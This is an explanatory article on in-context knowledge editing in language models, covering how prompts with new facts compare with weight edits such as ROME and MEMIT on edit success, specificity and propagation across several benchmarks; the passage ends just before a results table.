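# In-context knowledge editing: why new facts in a prompt carry through to their consequences, and when the model reverts to what it learned in training

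## What is in-context knowledge editing?

In-context knowledge editing changes a language model's answers about a fact by putting a new version of the fact in the prompt, without changing the model itself. People want to do this mostly because facts go out of date. If a company gets a new chief executive a month after a model finishes training, the model keeps giving the old name. Retraining a large model to fix one name costs far too much, so researchers have spent several years on cheaper ways to change single facts, which are together called knowledge editing. Many of the other methods change the model itself.

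### Where an answer comes from

A language model takes text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), the probability that this token comes next, written P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the billions of values set during training, and on the text so far, which starts with the prompt. The two obvious ways to get a different answer are therefore to change the weights or to change the text.

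*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT continues with "Seattle". The prompt does not contain the city, so the answer has to come from the model's weights. Parametric knowledge, or prior knowledge, is whatever a model can recall from its weights without help from the prompt.

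Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tesla, CEO, Elon Musk). An edit changes only the object, for instance from Elon Musk to Jack Ma. This notation makes it easy to link facts, because the object of one triple can be the subject of another, as Jack Ma is in (Jack Ma, citizenship, China). To test whether a model holds a fact, researchers ask for the object in several wordings and check whether the model produces it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes modifying a fact that the model already holds from injecting one that it lacks. When a relation can have many objects, as "sibling" can, an injection adds a name to the list and should leave the earlier names in place.

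### Changing the weights

The simplest weight edit is fine-tuning, or training the model a little more on text that states the new fact. A more targeted method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced. Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, has a feed-forward part that processes every token position separately. ROME treats one weight matrix W in that part, at a middle layer, as a lookup table that maps a vector standing for a subject (the key, k) to a vector carrying the subject's properties (the value, v), so that Wk ≈ v. To get the key k\* for Tesla, ROME runs the name through the model after 50 short random prefixes and averages the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new object, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Tesla is a". Finally,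 it adds a correction to W so that Wk\* = v\* holds exactly, while the other stored pairs change as little as possible in the least-squares sense. The correction has the form Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. It has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector.

After such an edit, everyone who uses the model gets the new answer without adding anything to their questions. But making the edit requires access to the model's weights, and ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues also point out that each edit works in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits, although a person would treat them as the same fact.

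### Changing the prompt

Cohen and colleagues used a much cruder method as a baseline. They put one sentence before the question, beginning with "Imagine that" because the new fact may contradict what the model learned in training. For the Tesla case, the sentence would be "Imagine that Jack Ma would have been the CEO of Tesla." *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter version, "Assume Tesla's CEO is Jack Ma". A prompt that states only the new fact, with no worked examples, is a plain-prompt edit.

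Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, express the difference between weight edits and in-context edits in symbols. A weight edit turns the model M into a new model M′, and the answer y to a question x then follows P_M′(y | x). An in-context edit leaves M unchanged and adds the fact f to the input, which gives P_M(y | x, f). Deleting f from the input undoes the edit. The method requires no access to weights or gradients, so it also works on models that companies offer only as a service. Cohen and colleagues could therefore test their in-context edit on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but ROME needs weights that OpenAI had not released.

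The text of the edit has to be included in every prompt. A single sentence adds little length, but IKE, the method of Zheng and colleagues, also adds worked examples of when to use the new fact and when to ignore it. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, measured an average of about 959 tokens per prompt with 32 examples. With more than a handful of edits, someone also has to keep a list of them and fetch the right one for each question. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Token Biaser*, describe in-context editing as prompting with facts that a retriever takes from an "edit memory".

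The term "edit" is slightly loose, because the old fact remains in the model's weights and the new one has to override it each time the model answers a question.

### What a good edit has to do

Suppose the prompt contains "Assume Tesla's CEO is Jack Ma". Four questions then test four different things.

| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer wanted after it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Tesla's CEO? | Elon Musk | Jack Ma | Edit success |
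| Who runs the carmaker Tesla? | Elon Musk | Jack Ma | Generality |
| What is the country of citizenship of Tesla's CEO? | United States | China | Propagation |
| Who is the CEO of SpaceX? | Elon Musk | Elon Musk | Specificity |

Edit success, which many papers call efficacy or reliability, is the minimum requirement, since a model can meet it by copying a name from the prompt. Generality tests whether the model gives the same name when the question is reworded.

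The citizenship question, from Bi and colleagues, is harder because China appears nowhere in the prompt. The model has to combine Jack Ma, from the new sentence, with his citizenship, from its weights. A question like this, whose answer requires a chain of two or more facts, is called a multi-hop question. Propagation (some papers say portability) is the extent to which answers about such consequences follow from the edit. Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" for the set of further facts that a model should add, change or drop after an edit. This set can be large. If Rome moves to France, so does the Colosseum, and the language on the streets presumably changes too. If a model never learned where Jack Ma comes from, a wrong answer about the citizenship of Tesla's CEO is unrelated to the edit, so Cohen and colleagues count only edits that succeeded and test questions that rest on facts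 the model could already supply.

SpaceX is in the table to check whether an edit changes facts it should leave alone. An edit that makes a model answer "Jack Ma" whenever a question mentions a CEO, or whenever the answer used to be Elon Musk, would easily pass the first two tests. Meng and colleagues therefore test specificity (also called "locality" or "retention") on neighbours of the edited fact, meaning other subjects with the same relation and the same old object. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) keep the subject and vary the relation instead. They edit OpenAI's chief scientist and then ask for its CEO. Distant facts are a weak test of specificity, because an edit can leave them intact while damaging closer ones. On zsRE, an older question set where the unrelated question could be about nearly anything, Meng and colleagues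 found almost the same specificity score for every method, including those that obviously damaged neighbouring facts.

Improving one measure can worsen another, so a high score on one of them can be very misleading. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on single new facts, edit success was 100% but specificity was 10.3%. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of edit success, generality and specificity, and doesn't include propagation. A harmonic mean stays low if any of its components is low, and fine-tuning scored 25.5.

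Researchers also differ in how they score an edit. Meng and colleagues, and many after them, count it as a success if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, even though the model might still output something else. Cohen and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens and check whether the right name appears, which is closer to what a user would see. Papers also define the measures differently. Huang and colleagues count reversed questions ("Of which company is Jakub Pachocki the Chief Scientist?") under generality, though a reversed question looks more like a consequence than a rewording. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines generality to include logical consequences but measures it only on paraphrases.

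### Why the tests use false facts

Most of the new facts in these tests are false, such as the claim that Jack Ma runs Tesla. If a new fact were true, the model might have already learned it in training, so a correct answer after the edit would be little evidence that the edit worked.

Before editing anything, Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, on three common test sets built on real facts. It already got 47% of the questions right on the first, 37% on the second and 61% on the third. Several editing methods then scored close to 100%, but a good part of that score came from questions the model could already answer.

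A counterfactual edit, which replaces a true fact with a false one, mostly avoids this problem. CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues built for this purpose, has 21,919 records, each with a false object whose initial probability is low compared with that of the true one. Even so, in unedited GPT-J the false object is already more probable than the true one about 16% of the time. Cohen and colleagues make their false facts by drawing a new object of the same type as the old one, so the capital of France might become London but never a person or a date.

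Huang and colleagues instead used true facts and kept only the questions that a given model got wrong, so the starting score is exactly zero. One fine-tuning method that had scored almost 100% on the older sets fixed only around 60% of the errors in two of their three models. Their approach is closer to what people want editing for, but it needs a new set of questions for every model, while counterfactuals are easier to reuse. Counterfactuals are probably also a harsher test of a prompt than most real updates, because placing Jack Ma at Tesla is stranger than naming a real successor and conflicts with much of what the model learned in training.

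### How it differs from retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also puts useful text in front of a question. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. For the model, there may be no difference between RAG and in-context editing, especially when the edits come from an edit memory.

Knowledge editing and RAG have different aims. Wang and colleagues say that RAG supplements a model's knowledge, while editing overwrites particular facts and has to leave the rest alone. *Self-Tuning* (2024), a paper on teaching models from raw documents, makes much the same distinction. If a RAG system finds a news story about Tesla's new CEO, it only has to get the answer about Tesla right, whereas an editing method also has to leave unrelated facts unchanged, such as who runs SpaceX.

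Wang and colleagues tried to show that this matters in practice. They used a retriever that other researchers had trained for RAG to build editing prompts on CounterFact for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Edit success was 83%, but only 8% of the neighbouring facts kept their old answers. With a retriever they had trained for editing, the figures were 96% and 60%. The gap is large, but they ran the RAG retriever unmodified on a task it wasn't trained for, so the result is better evidence about that retriever than about any deep divide between the two fields. *Self-Tuning* lists irrelevant passages and conflict with prior knowledge among the weaknesses of RAG, and both can also affect in-context edits.

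### One name, several methods

Scores from different papers are easy to misread because the same name can refer to different methods. The worst case is "ICE", short for in-context editing. Cohen and colleagues use it for their "Imagine that" sentence. Huang and colleagues use it for giving the new fact with no worked examples. They credit this method to Zheng and colleagues, whose own paper calls it PROMPT and treats it as a baseline. Bi and colleagues use ICE for the whole family of prompting methods. *In-Context Editing* (2024) uses it for a method that tunes the model's weights by gradient and uses context only to shape the training target.

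The meaning of "IKE" has also shifted. In the strict sense, it is the 2023 method from Zheng and colleagues, which uses worked examples to show a model when to use the new fact and when to leave an answer alone. Bi and colleagues report results for IKE, but their examples are multi-hop questions with step-by-step reasoning, which makes the prompt rather different. Wang and colleagues call the plain-prompt edit "FactPrompt", and Youssef and colleagues call it "baseline".

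## How is an editing prompt built, and what does each part do?

A plain-prompt edit such as "Assume the Space Needle is in Rome" gives a model the new fact but doesn't show which other answers should change. It doesn't rule out "Rome" as the answer for other Seattle landmarks, and models often give it. IKE adds worked examples to show the model where the edit applies, and many later editing prompts are variations on this design.

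### The worked examples in IKE

Each example contains a new fact, an unfinished sentence and the correct ending for that sentence. Zheng and colleagues use three kinds. A copy example repeats the sentence of the new fact and ends with the new object. An update example rewords the sentence but ends the same way. A retain example has a sentence about a different subject and ends with the answer that was true all along. Here is a short prompt in their format, with one example of each kind and then the edit itself:

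```
New Fact: The Louvre is in the city of Vienna. Prompt: The Louvre is in the city of Vienna.
New Fact: The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of Lisbon. Prompt: To see the Brandenburg Gate, fly to Lisbon.
New Fact: Big Ben is in the city of Madrid. Prompt: Buckingham Palace is in the city of London.
New Fact: The Space Needle is in the city of Rome. Prompt: The Space Needle is in the city of
```

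The model continues the last line, and the edit has worked if it writes "Rome". To test specificity, a researcher changes only the final sentence, to "Pike Place Market is in the city of", and the model should still write "Seattle". The Big Ben line demonstrates this case, since Buckingham Palace stays in London when Big Ben moves to Madrid.

Let f be the new fact, C the examples and x the question. If x asks about the edited fact, the prompt should make the probability of the new answer, P(y\* | x, f, C), as high as possible. If x asks about anything else, the probability of any answer y, P(y | x, f, C), should stay close to P(y | x), its probability without the edit. The prompt contains no explicit rule for telling these cases apart, so the model has to infer one from the examples.

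A full IKE prompt has 32 examples: 4 copy, 12 update and 16 retain, so half of them are about leaving facts unchanged. Zheng and colleagues took the examples from CounterFact records outside their test set, so the new facts in them are false, like the edit itself.

The examples are chosen for their similarity to the edit. A small sentence encoder (a model that turns text into a vector) encodes the new fact together with its old and new answers, and does the same for every candidate record. The 32 records with the highest cosine similarity to the edit become the examples. They are ordered from least to most similar, so the closest one comes just before the edit, and a preset pattern spreads the three kinds of example through the list.

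Youssef and colleagues print a complete prompt of this sort, which changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. All 32 examples are about somebody's mother tongue, and most of the retain examples end in "French". Two of them give Montesquieu's native language, which is also one of the questions CounterFact uses to test this edit's specificity, so a model could answer it correctly by copying from the prompt. It is unclear how often this happens across the whole test set, but it probably makes IKE's specificity look somewhat better than it is.

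### Taking the prompt apart

Zheng and colleagues removed or changed one part of the prompt at a time and tested each version on GPT-J. GPT-J dates from 2021, so the exact numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

| Prompt | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| New fact only | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE, 32 examples | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| IKE, 4 examples | 83.5 | 67.5 |
| IKE without copy examples | 96.9 | 73.9 |
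| IKE without update examples | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| IKE without retain examples | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| IKE with randomly chosen examples | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| IKE with examples in random order | 95.4 | 75.1 |

The retain examples matter most. Without them, every example ends in the new object, so the model picks up that pattern and gives the new object for nearly everything. Specificity drops to 11.5, far worse than with no examples at all. Without update examples, specificity returns to the level of the unedited model, but generality falls by 21 points, because the remaining examples only show the new object after an exact repeat of the new fact. The copy examples contribute very little, since a model can already copy a name from its prompt.

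Whatever pushes the model harder to accept the new fact also tends to make it apply that fact where it doesn't belong, a trade-off that recurs in later work. A reworded sentence about the Space Needle and a sentence about Pike Place Market have the same relation and the same old answer, Seattle, and differ only in subject. Anything that makes "Rome" more likely after "is in the city of" will make it more likely in both.

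The trade-off between generality and specificity isn't strict, though. Choosing examples by similarity instead of at random raised specificity by 32 points and lowered generality by less than one. Larger models also do better on both. With the 175-billion-parameter OPT, an open model from Meta, IKE scored 98.8 on generality and 85.1 on specificity, compared with the unedited model's specificity of 86.9. The trade-off is worst when the model has little information for telling questions the new fact should affect from those it shouldn't. With four examples, for instance, GPT-J applied the new fact to rewordings less reliably than when it was given the fact alone, and its specificity was still well below what it reached with the full prompt.

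All of these tests state the new fact in a single sentence, in the same format as the question. Zheng and colleagues also tried 100 cases where the fact appeared in a longer Wikipedia passage, with the new object swapped in. IKE then scored 75 for accepting the edit and 73 for specificity, compared with 65 and 64 for the passage without examples. The examples still help, but the model no longer accepts nearly every edit.

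### What a score of 100 means

The table omits edit success because it was at least 99.6 with every prompt that contained an edit. This efficacy score, from Meng and colleagues, only measures whether the new object o\* is more probable than the old object oᶜ, so even a score of 100 does not show that the model would ever generate the new answer. Suppose a model continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Rome" at 3%, "Seattle" at 2% and "the" at 40%. The edit counts as a success, although the model will most likely write "the".

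Meng and colleagues also defined a magnitude, the average of P(o\*) − P(oᶜ), which measures how much more probable the new answer is than the old one. It can show a large difference between prompts with similar scores. On reworded questions with GPT-J, the bare fact scored 91.0 and IKE scored 95.2, but their magnitudes were 33 and 65 points.

The same edits can score very differently under different scoring rules. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested a plain-prompt editor that put 16 new facts at a time in front of GPT-J. Over all types of test question in CounterFact, the editor scored 79% when they compared the probabilities of the new and old answers, 51% when they searched 20 generated tokens for the right answer, and 39% when they required each token of the answer to be the model's top choice. The unedited model already scored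 61% under the probability comparison, partly because the test set includes neighbouring facts that should keep their old answers.

The choice of rule can also change which method scores highest. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many facts into the weights at once, came first under the probability comparison with 87%, but fell behind the plain prompt under both of the other rules. Searching the generated text can also produce false matches. One model continued "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with a passage on his career in parliament, and got credit for "Rome" because the passage later gave Rome as his birthplace.

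Different groups' figures for IKE can therefore differ widely. On CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B, Youssef and colleagues compared probabilities and measured 100% edit success for IKE and 99.8% for the bare fact. Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, counted how often the model actually output the new object, and got 75% for IKE and 48% for the bare fact. Their set-ups differ in other ways too, but the choice of measure probably explains most of the gap.

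### Learning which examples to include

IKE uses the same number of examples for every edit, easy or hard. DR-IKE (Nafee et al.) keeps the copy and update examples fixed and trains a small retriever to choose among the retain examples. During training, the retriever adds one example at a time, and the frozen language model answers the edited question after each addition. The reward is +1 if the answer is the new object and −1 otherwise. If an added example turns a right answer wrong, DR-IKE raises the score that further examples must reach.

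Training with this reward never tests a neighbouring fact, so a retain example can't raise the reward by helping the model keep Pike Place Market in Seattle. It can easily lower the reward by pulling the model back towards the old answer on the edited question. The reward therefore favours dropping the retain examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, edit success rose from 76% with IKE to 89% with DR-IKE, while specificity fell from 76% to 66%. On Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model available only as a service, edit success rose from 69% to 91% and specificity fell from 57% to 46%.

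Some of the retain examples seem unnecessary. When Nafee and colleagues ranked them with the trained retriever and kept only the higher-ranked half, edit success on Llama-3.1-8B was 86%, ten points above IKE's, and specificity was 78%, two points above IKE's. They tested only 100 edits, so the gain in specificity could be noise, but removing half of the retain examples did no visible harm.

MO-IKE, from Wang and colleagues, changes the reward. It also lets the retriever choose among all three kinds of example, put them in any order, and pick a "stop" action when the prompt is good enough. The reward for a finished prompt is

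r = R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂

where R is 1 if the model gives the new object for the edited question, C₁ is 1 if it fails on a rewording, and C₂ is 1 if it gets a neighbouring fact wrong. Both weights λ are 1. A prompt that makes the edit but also moves Pike Place Market to Rome now earns 0 instead of 1. For each training edit the retriever builds eight prompts, and the update makes the choices in the better-scoring ones more likely.

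On Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over five training runs, MO-IKE raised edit success from DR-IKE's 87.1% to 91.1% and specificity from 41.0% to 63.4%, but generality fell from 79.1% to 77.7%. One edit in the paper's case study changes the language of the animator Ivan Ivanov-Vano from Russian to French. DR-IKE dropped every retain example, and the model then also answered "French" for Vladimir Smirnov. With the IKE prompt, the model still answered "Russian" for Smirnov but did not adopt the edit. MO-IKE's prompt mixed the three kinds of examples, and the model gave the intended answer for both men.

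Wang and colleagues blame DR-IKE's poor specificity on its reward, but their ablation, from a single run on the same model, only partly supports this.

| Method | Edit success | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact only | 55.3 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| IKE | 78.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| DR-IKE | 85.0 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| MO-IKE, rewarded for edit success only | 91.3 | 77.0 | 50.0 |
| MO-IKE, full reward | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 |

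Without any penalties, MO-IKE is trained for the same narrow goal as DR-IKE, yet its specificity is 15 points higher. Adding the penalties raises it another 8 points. So about two thirds of the improvement over DR-IKE came from something other than the penalties, perhaps the freedom to choose and order all the examples, or the different training algorithm. Making the penalty for damaged neighbours 100 times larger didn't change specificity, which suggests a limit to what selecting better examples can do for this model.

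Edit success is becoming less of a problem on newer models. On Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, ordinary IKE already had 98.7% edit success and 94.7% generality, but only 46.3% specificity. MO-IKE raised specificity to 53.0%, and DR-IKE lowered it to 30.0%. Results were much worse on UniEdit, a set of 311,000 edits across many subjects. On Llama-3.2-3B, MO-IKE had 51.3% edit success and 14.3% specificity there, compared with 81.7% and 7.0% for the bare fact. MO-IKE still had the best overall score, but far fewer of its edits succeeded than with the bare fact, and it left only a few more neighbouring facts intact.

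A trained retriever carries over between models. The one trained on Llama-3.2-3B worked about as well on Mistral-7B as one trained on Mistral-7B itself. However, choosing the examples took about 0.8 seconds per question, compared with 0.1 seconds for generating the answer.

### Replacing the examples with learned markers

Youssef and colleagues tried to get the effect of examples without including any in the prompt. They put the new fact between two short runs of special tokens, which they call persuasion tokens and which have no meaning in ordinary text. Training adjusts only these tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them inside the model).

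The training target depends on the question. For the edited fact and its rewordings, the model's output with the short prompt should match its output with the full IKE prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, measures the mismatch. For neighbouring facts, the target is the unedited model's output with no prompt. This matters because imitating IKE exactly would also have reproduced the damage it does to those facts.

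On CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B with seven markers on each side of the fact scored 99.0 for generality and 84.0 for specificity. IKE scored 98.8 and 73.8, and the unedited model's specificity was 85.5. The markers therefore nearly removed the trade-off between generality and specificity on this test, although the training and test edits came from the same data set and were very similar. Specificity falls again when the prompt contains many other edits.

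The prompts are also far shorter, averaging 58 tokens with ten markers on each side, compared with 959 for IKE. An answer took 0.03 seconds instead of 0.17. Training took about 15 and a half hours on Qwen2.5-7B, and Youssef and colleagues calculate that the computing time saved would exceed this after roughly 398,000 questions. Training the markers also requires access to the model's internals, so users of closed models lose one of the main attractions of editing by prompt, which is that it works without such access.

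### Leaving the edit out

Every method described so far puts the new fact in the prompt and relies on the model to ignore it when the question is unrelated. The alternative is to check first whether the question relates to the edit. *CLICKER* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check for edits that have to work across languages, such as when the new fact is in English and the question is in Chinese.

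CLICKER keeps the new facts in an edit memory. For each question, a retriever finds the most similar fact. If the similarity passes a threshold, the fact goes into the prompt with worked examples in both languages. Otherwise, the model gets the question alone. Jiang and colleagues trained the retriever on questions that resemble an edit but aren't about it, to teach it to return nothing for "What is the official language of South Africa?" when the edit concerns the United Nations.

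They tested the method on a version of CounterFact in five languages, with ten unrelated questions per edit that all use the same relation as the edit. With edits in English and questions in the other four languages, the method scored 99.8% on specificity on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 22.8% for IKE, and 84.5% on edit success, compared with 33.8%. These figures count only exact matches with the expected answer, which is part of the reason IKE scores so low.

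Nearly all of the specificity comes from the check. When Jiang and colleagues removed it and always inserted the fact and its examples, specificity for English edits and Chinese questions fell from 98.0% to 0.1%, while edit success stayed at 93.0%. GPT-J showed the same effect without retain examples, but less strongly. CLICKER has no examples of leaving a fact alone (its "retain" examples are what IKE calls copy examples), so everything in its prompt pushes the model towards the new answer. This is harmless only if the prompt isn't used for unrelated questions.

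A specificity of 99.8% therefore mostly measures the retriever. If the retriever returns nothing, the model's input hasn't changed, so its answer can't change. The retriever's task was easy in some respects, since its training questions came from the same data set as the test and the memory held fewer than a thousand facts. Retrieving only the relevant fact also eases IKE's own limit on how many edits fit in one prompt. But no retriever can help when the model still gives the answer it learned in training even when the right edit is in the prompt.

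The check could also withhold a new fact when the model needs it to work out a consequence. Jiang and colleagues define the reach of an edit as the original question, its rewordings and their translations. If an edit changes who Tesla's CEO is, a question about the CEO's citizenship falls outside that definition, although its answer depends on the edit. A retriever that has learned to reject anything but a rewording could therefore leave the new fact out of the prompt. The study's three measures cover only the edited fact, its rewordings and unrelated facts, so a method could score close to 100 on all three and still fail on questions like this one.

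## Do consequences follow better from a prompt than from a weight edit?

Consequences follow better from a prompt in most published comparisons, often by a wide margin. Researchers began building tests of propagation in 2023. The first results favoured even a crude prompt over ROME, but they counted only edits that had already worked. A broader comparison from 2026 includes failed edits, and the gap is still large. Newer weight-editing methods designed to carry consequences along do much better than ROME, but their main experiments don't compare them with a prompt.

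### Six kinds of consequence

Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits test covers facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. One of its edits gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows how the six criteria apply to this edit.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
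| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

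Preservation and relation specificity test whether the edit leaves other facts unchanged. The other four criteria measure propagation, but one of them, subject aliasing, is close to a reworded question, and accuracy on it was at least 86.8% for every model and method.

The edits come from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and are split into three subsets. The "recent" subset has 2,000 true facts from the 250 days after July 2022, meant to be too new for the models to have learned. The "random" subset has 1,000 false edits to subjects that range from obscure to well known, and the "popular" subset has 1,000 false edits to subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Popularity matters because more facts depend on a popular subject. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalisation was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

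### A one-sentence prompt against ROME

Cohen and colleagues asked models these questions after a ROME edit and, separately, after their "Imagine that" sentence. Averaged over the three subsets, GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored more than 10 points higher with the sentence than with ROME, and LLaMA-7B scored 29 points higher. On the random subset alone, GPT-NeoX scored 81.0 with the sentence and 58.3 with ROME, while LLaMA-7B scored 82.5 with the sentence and 48.7 with ROME.

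After a ROME edit, the model got fewer of the new fact's consequences right than it did with the prompt, and it lost more of the subject's unrelated facts. On LLaMA-7B with popular subjects, logical generalisation was 22.0% with ROME and 57.2% with the prompt. Relation specificity, the share of questions about the subject's unrelated facts that the model answered correctly, was 20.6% with ROME and 78.0% with the prompt. The model had answered all of those questions correctly before the edit.

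Prompting did not always beat weight editing. On GPT-NeoX with recent facts, the prompt scored 29.0% on compositionality I, while ROME scored 54.3%. GPT-3, the largest model in the study, was weak on logical generalisation. It scored only 33.3% on the recent subset, where its average across tests was 82.8%, and 31.0% on the popular subset.

Much of this weakness came from models declining to answer. Cohen and colleagues sampled 200 failures for each method and sorted them by hand. With the prompt, LLaMA-7B gave a reply such as "unknown" or "a mystery" in 71% of its failures, repeated the old answer in 11%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 18%. After ROME edits, the shares were 45%, 20.5% and 34.5%. For most users, "unknown" is less harmful than a confident wrong name. In a separate sample of 100 logical generalisation questions, GPT-3 abstained on 49% and LLaMA-7B on 28%, which probably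 explains why GPT-3, the larger model, scored lower.

Some of these abstentions may be sensible. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that an edit can have more than one valid consequence. If Alice becomes Carol's sibling, Alice's father might now be Carol's father, or Carol's father might now be Alice's. RippleEdits is inconsistent about this. One of its rules gives a person their new sibling's mother, but its example for relation specificity has Prince keep his own mother. A model that answers "unknown" to such a question counts as failing.

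### Edits that the test leaves out

RippleEdits filters out failed edits, as well as questions that rest on facts the model didn't know beforehand. Its scores therefore estimate

P(consequence correct | edit took hold, underlying facts known)

and not the chance that a user gets the right answer. The two can rank methods differently. Suppose a prompt takes hold for half of all edits and 80% of the consequences then follow, while a weight edit takes hold 95% of the time and 50% follow. The prompt wins on RippleEdits by 80 to 50. If failed edits never lead to the right consequence, though, the weight edit gives the right answer more often overall, 47.5% of the time against 40%.

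Cohen and colleagues report no prompt results for GPT-2 or GPT-J because at most 20% of the edits in each subset were testable. When they edited GPT-J's weights instead, an average of 717 of the 1,000 random edits passed the same filter. The filter's condition on prior knowledge doesn't depend on the editing method, so the difference must arise because the "Imagine that" sentence usually failed to make GPT-J produce even the new fact. The published averages don't show this failure because they leave GPT-J out.

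GPT-3 did better, but the filter kept only 822 of its 2,000 recent edits, 760 of the random ones and 665 of the popular ones. The filter removed both edits that failed and edits whose consequences GPT-3 couldn't have known, and these counts don't separate the two. Cohen and colleagues also filtered each method separately, so the prompt and ROME may have been scored on partly different edits. If a prompt mainly fails on facts that the model learned strongly, the edits left in its score could be the easier ones.

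The filter is still reasonable for testing whether a model can use a fact it has accepted. On that narrower question, the evidence for the prompt is good.

### Weight edits on multi-hop questions

In *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested weight edits on longer chains of facts. Each question links two to four facts, and the edits change at least one of them and sometimes all. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before the edits, the chain runs from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton, Pixar and then Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator, and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. To answer "Beijing", the model also has to recall that Watt worked at the University of Glasgow.

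Zhong and colleagues built the test from chains of common entities in Wikidata, dropping any chain with an unedited fact that GPT-J couldn't recall. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly. The main experiments use 3,000 chains with false edits. A second set has 1,868 chains with real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as new heads of government.

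Unlike RippleEdits, MQuAKE keeps failed edits in the score and reports separately how many facts the model can recall. These are the results for GPT-J on the false edits, in per cent:

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
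| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

MEND trains a small network to turn the gradient from fine-tuning into a more targeted weight update. The "no edit" row uses the original answers, so it shows how well GPT-J can chain facts it learned during pretraining.

After MEMIT edits, GPT-J could recite every fact in 91% of the chains but correctly answered only 7% of the questions that combine them. Failed edits can therefore explain little of the gap. A general inability to chain facts can't explain much of it either, since the unedited model got 40% right. Asking the model to reason step by step helped most with ROME edits, but the ROME-edited model still scored only half as high as the unedited one.

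Results on real updates were more mixed. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT recalled 100% of the edited facts but answered 0.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly, while the unedited model scored 34.3% when graded against the old answers. With step-by-step reasoning, the model edited with MEND reached 38.2%, not far below the unedited model's 46.8%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND may happen to suit relations such as "head of state". A model can therefore sometimes use a fact written into its weights to answer a multi-hop question, at least when it writes out each step.

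MQuAKE doesn't test a plain-prompt edit, so these results alone can't show that a prompt would do better. The study's own method, MeLLo, looks up edits while the model works through sub-questions, and it did far better than the weight edits. But MeLLo also breaks the question into parts for the model, so not all of its advantage comes from having the facts in the prompt.

### Retrieved edits against nine kinds of weight edit

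Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made a broader and more recent comparison in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They tested nine methods that change a model's weights or add new ones against a simple retrieval method called SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning). The nine include ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method that restricts each update to directions meant to leave stored knowledge unchanged. SCR keeps the edits as text and adds those relevant to each question to the prompt.

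The models wrote free-form answers, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each one meant the same as the expected answer. Its judgments agreed with human ratings in 96% of 250 sampled cases. The single-edit tests covered one edit at a time. In the sequential tests, edits accumulated until the model, or SCR's list, contained the whole data set.

The table shows zsRE results in per cent. For each model and measure, "best weight edit" means the highest-scoring weight-editing method tested, so the method can differ between cells.

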